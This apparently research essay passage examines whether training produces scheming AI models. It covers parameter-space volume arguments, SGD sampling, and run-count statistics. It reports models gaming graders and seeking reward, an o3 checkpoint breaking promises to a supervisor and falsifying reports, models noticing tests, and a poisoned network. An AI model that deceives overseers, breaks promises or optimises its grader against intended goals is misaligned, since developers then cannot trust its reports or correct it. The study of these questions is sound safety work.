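The number of parameters doesn't appear here either, though λ can't exceed half that number. But developers usually train larger models on more data, and a thousand times as much data would multiply the first region's advantage by another million. Scaling up could therefore change the share of schemers a great deal, in either direction, even if the number of parameters has no direct effect.

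### Measuring the volume

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of the region around a trained network in which its behavior barely changes. They move the network's parameters in random directions and measure how far they can go in each before its predictions change by more than a set amount, usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01. They then combine these distances into a volume, weighted by the distribution of random starting values. The result estimates the probability that parameters drawn at random from that distribution would give a network that behaves almost identically to the trained one.

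For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, that probability came out at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is equivalent to specifying 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per parameter, whereas Morris and colleagues found that models store about 3.6 bits of data per parameter.

Some of that difference may come from the method, which tends to underestimate volume. It is like estimating a needle's size from the distance between its center and its surface in random directions. Nearly all of those distances are short, so the needle seems much smaller than it is. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more often in directions that seem flat, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

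When Scherlis and Belrose made the tolerance stricter, Pythia's volume shrank about as fast as it would if every parameter mattered. The exponent in the formula above was about half the number of parameters, the highest possible value. Studies of learning coefficients find lower values. Scherlis and Belrose think theirs may be higher because they measured changes in the model's predictions instead of its training error, or because they weighted the volume by the starting distribution. Two networks of the same size that both behaved like Pythia would lose volume at the same rate, so the ratio of their volumes would not depend on the tolerance.

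They also compared an ordinary image classifier of 3.4 million parameters with a poisoned one. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but fell below the ordinary network at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. They could detect the difference in volume even on training pictures, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

Scherlis and Belrose hope volume measurements could eventually help detect scheming. However, the poisoned network had a small volume because it had learned something complicated. If schemers have simpler goals than non-schemers, a scheming model could have the larger volume.

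### Does SGD favor larger volumes?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the solutions that SGD finds with those that random sampling would find. They used small networks on problems with two possible answers, such as whether a film review was positive. In each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different starting values and generally stopped each one as soon as it got every training example right. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same answers on a test set.

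They then estimated how often each function would appear among networks with randomly chosen parameters that fitted the training data. Sampling directly would take far too long, so they used an approximation based on very wide networks. The estimates closely matched how often SGD found each function. Some functions that fitted the training data were hundreds of orders of magnitude more likely than others under random sampling, and SGD mostly found the likely ones, which tended to be simple and accurate.

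This suggests that a network's architecture determines most of its inductive bias, and that SGD adds little. But the smaller differences could still matter for scheming. A thousandfold preference is slight compared with hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it would almost cancel the 1,024-to-1 ratio between the two idealized solutions. The experiment also couldn't distinguish a schemer from a non-schemer that gave the same answers on the test set, because it would treat them as the same function.

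Scherlis and Belrose think SGD probably does not sample exactly by volume. Suppose the error has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Plain gradient descent multiplies the initial spread of the parameters in each direction by e^(−curvature × time). After 10 units of time, the spread is 0.00005 of its original size in the steeper direction and 0.37 in the flatter one, a ratio of about 1 to 8,100. If training sampled by volume, the ratio would be only about 1 to 3.2.

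*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that random noise in the training steps would make SGD sample solutions by volume if the noise were equally strong in all directions, stayed constant and had the right overall strength. In practice, the noise is stronger in steeper directions, so the first condition doesn't hold.

The choice of optimizer may matter too. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter separately, partly cancel the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume. But in Mingard and colleagues' small experiments, Adam's results also closely matched those of random sampling.

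Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker claim more plausible, that the chance of training ending up in a region of good solutions is proportional to the region's volume, even if training doesn't sample by volume within the region. If schemers and non-schemers occupy separate regions, that would be enough for volume to determine the share of schemers. Their results are consistent with the weaker claim but don't establish it. Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more precise test, which would measure how many starting points lead to each kind of behavior after training.

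Even that would apply only to training that starts from random parameters. Reward training starts from a pretrained model and may reach nearby solutions more easily than distant ones. Schemers could be rare in parameter space as a whole but common near that model, or the reverse.

The commenter who imagined the quadrillion-layer transformer accepts that training can change the odds enormously. In the commenter's made-up numbers, a random superintelligent network has practically no chance of being friendly, while one built from a pretrained model has about a 20% chance, which rises to about 50% after further training. The commenter treats counting arguments as some evidence, but thinks almost all the work of estimating the odds is in determining how the details of training change them.

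## Has the frequency of scheming-like behavior been measured across sizes and runs?

The most direct way to estimate the share of schemers would be to train models of several sizes many times each and count how many of the models scheme. Counting incidents would not be enough. If testers saw scheming-like behavior in 5% of all trials of 20 models, each from a separate training run, one model might be doing it every time, or all 20 might be doing it occasionally. The counting argument is about how many of the 20 models are schemers, but testing a single model shows only how often that model misbehaves.

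The closest evidence on how often scheming-like behavior arises across model sizes and training runs comes from studies of reward-seeking, which overlaps with scheming and is easier to detect. Experiments that plant the behavior, such as Sleeper Agents, can't measure how often it arises on its own.

### Reward-seeking during one training run

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints (saved copies) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers were from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward.

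These usually lead to the same behavior. Stating a conflict between them in a prompt doesn't work well either, because a model may recognize the test. One model said it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents:

1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a world in which the grader rewards one coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
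2. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on these documents.
3. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the style.

They measured the difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(odds of the style if the grader wants it) − ln(odds of the style if the other authority wants it)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users' preference. The documents had to say that the two conflict because a helpful model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

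Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. The method usually identified that authority, although a model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to the o3 checkpoints, using style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed little. The grader's gap clearly grew in two of the four main sets, and the results were mixed in the other two.

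Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. In the documents, the grader rewarded either finishing the task or being honest, and OpenAI's leadership wanted the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
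|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty mostly stopped it from doing so. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

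All the checkpoints had the same number of parameters, so model size can't explain the change. Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints had learned the documents better, or had reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them. They found that neither these nor the other explanations they examined accounted for the results.

The study still provides little evidence about how often training produces schemers. It covers one run, and its definition of reward-seeking includes both models that pursue reward for its own sake and models that pursue it to protect some other goal. Only the second kind could be schemers, and the two would behave alike in these tests. Schoen, a co-author of the study, describes related work in which a model undergoing capabilities training increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions. That work also followed a model through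 training rather than comparing many runs.

### Other training runs

The result may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why. Perhaps Olmo's reinforcement learning was too short or too narrow, or its earlier training made reward-seeking less likely.

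Reinforcement learning did change another behavior in the Olmo family. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* discusses two 32-billion-parameter models with the same pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. The one that received about three more weeks of reinforcement learning mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be in a test.

The rate also varied by training stage. It was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply when it learned from preferences between answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. Someone comparing models of different sizes at different stages could mistake this variation for an effect of size. A model that openly mentions a test may have no hidden goal, even though a schemer needs to know when it is being tested.

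Training a model to cheat can make it more of a reward-seeker, though the size of the effect can differ greatly between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in programming tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a much larger model.

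*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tracks broader misalignment in open models as they learn to cheat. It charts how the rate changed during training for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, but this was one of the most misaligned models, so its rate can't be treated as typical.

### How unrewarded traits spread

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes under selection. In the simplest case, where each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the equation is:

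change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its answers. Those answers succeed 60% of the time, and the others 50%. The average reward is 0.52, and the covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.016. One round of selection therefore raises the trait's frequency by 3.1 percentage points, to 23.1%. If the success rates stay the same, the frequency reaches about 61% after ten rounds.

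The study first tested the equation on a simple artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended on a response's quality, not on the trait, but the trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. The study then tested how accurately the equation tracks traits in small language models during reinforcement learning.

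If schemers and non-schemers earn the same reward, the covariance between scheming and reward is zero, and this kind of selection doesn't change the share of schemers. The share then depends on how common scheming was beforehand and on any other biases in training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Training diversity may be one such pressure, since *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

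As a simplified example, suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit specific to that environment or by working out what the grader rewards. Each habit starts out 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader, and each training step multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in the current environment by 1.01.

With 1,000 steps in one environment, both strategies grow by the same factor, so the habit stays 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader. With 100 steps in each of ten environments, each habit grows by a factor of only 2.7, while reasoning about the grader grows by a factor of about 21,000 and ends up nearly eight times as common as any one habit.

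In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

The example with habits overstates how well rare strategies do, because it assumes that they get as much practice as common ones. A model can be rewarded only for what it tries, so rare strategies get less practice. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, strategies that a model explores early gain a growing advantage, so the outcome depends partly on what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

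Neither the Price equation nor the example with habits includes the number of parameters. But developers often give larger models more varied training, so reward-seeking could become more common with scale even if size had no effect. Variety alone wouldn't favor schemers over models that seek reward for its own sake, since both can use the same general strategy.

### Do larger models fail more consistently?

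A schemer's misbehavior would serve a goal, so one might expect it to be consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how consistent models' errors are by generally giving a model the same task at least 30 times. They divided its error into bias², which comes from making the same mistake repeatedly, and variance, which comes from answers that change between attempts. The share that comes from variance is the model's error-incoherence:

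error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 for both. The large model makes fewer errors and varies less, but its error-incoherence is 50%, compared with 25% for the small one.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Reasoning length had a clearer effect. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, including when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

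In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers of several sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as model size increased, but bias fell much faster. The researchers infer that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

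Hägele and colleagues conclude that increasing model size alone probably won't make errors consistent, and that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They also caution that consistent errors could come to dominate if developers reward the wrong thing. However, most of their tests had correct answers, which a scheming model would usually try to give. Its mistakes on hard questions could be as haphazard as any other model's.

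The o3 results may be an example. If keeping the promise is the correct behavior, a model that breaks it 40% of the time has a bias² of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, so its error-incoherence is 60%. A model that breaks it 87% of the time has a bias² of 0.76 and a variance of 0.11, so its error-incoherence is 13%. The late checkpoint was therefore more dishonest than the early one, and more consistently so, when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task.

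Error-incoherence also describes variation across one model's repeated attempts, not differences between training runs. Twenty runs could produce twenty models that each pursue a different goal with perfect consistency.

Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Systems that optimize one fixed objective make up a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that change over time. This is also a counting argument, but it suggests that schemers are unlikely, since they would need a stable goal. It has the same weakness as the argument for scheming, because both rely on inferring a probability from a count.

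### Size, training and ability

It is hard to tell whether size matters by comparing released models of different sizes, because larger models often have more training, or more varied training, and are usually more capable. Suppose a developer's small model misbehaves in 2% of trials and its large model in 12%, but the large model also had much more reinforcement learning. The table shows two explanations that fit these results equally well.

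| Model | Rate if only training matters | Rate if only size matters |
|---|---|---|
| Small, little training (released) | 2% | 2% |
| Small, much training (never built) | 12% | 2% |
| Large, little training (never built) | 2% | 12% |
| Large, much training (released) | 12% | 12% |

Separating the explanations would require testing models that the developer never built. Testing more released models doesn't help if size and training increase together in all of them. If they increase at different rates, a statistical analysis might separate their effects, but models from different developers also differ in data, architecture and safety training. Kimi K2.5 shifted less toward the grader than gpt-oss-120b did, but this is weak evidence that size protects against reward-seeking.

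General ability is harder to isolate because it results partly from size and training. A small model that is as capable as a large one must have had some other advantage, such as more training or better data, so matching models on ability introduces a new difference between them. Matching can also hide a real effect of size. If larger models scheme more because they are better at detecting that they are in training, the difference might disappear when equally capable models are compared.

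Testing the counting argument requires separating the effect of spare capacity from the effect of ability. If spare capacity makes schemers more common, adding parameters should raise their share even when the model becomes no more capable. But a small model with excellent training could be as likely to scheme as a large one if scheming depends on ability instead.

Højmark and colleagues followed one model through training, which removes differences in size but not the link between training and ability. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that the organization now concentrates on how factors such as longer reinforcement learning tasks shape behavior, because tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do.

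### How many runs a count would need

Even with size and training separated, measuring how often scheming-like behavior appears takes many runs, because chance can strongly affect what reinforcement learning produces. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times, letting it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Half the runs used one wording of the rating request and half used another. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

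The results varied widely. Some models claimed to have feelings, one kind professed loyalty to a political party, and another praised its own answers to earn a high reward. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and notes that many of the models answered "yes" to almost any question, which inflates the number that claimed feelings. A reward that the model chooses for itself also constrains its behavior much less than a grader that checks its work. The experiment shows how far runs can diverge when the reward only loosely constrains behavior, but it didn't test for scheming and used only one model size.

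Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied unintended goals more directly. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. This method can show how training history affects an agent's goals, but it doesn't measure the frequency of schemers among large language models. That would require repeating the training of such models.

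If n independent runs produce no schemers, the highest frequency that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs with no schemer | Upper limit on the frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer would need this many runs for each model size and each type of training it wanted to compare. Chang and colleagues' study of refusals repeated pretraining at three sizes, but it used only three runs per size in that comparison and no model above 1 billion parameters. The o3 evidence comes from a far more capable model, but only a single run.

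These limits also assume that testers would recognize every schemer. If they caught only half, 60 runs with no detected schemer would be compatible with a frequency of almost 10%.
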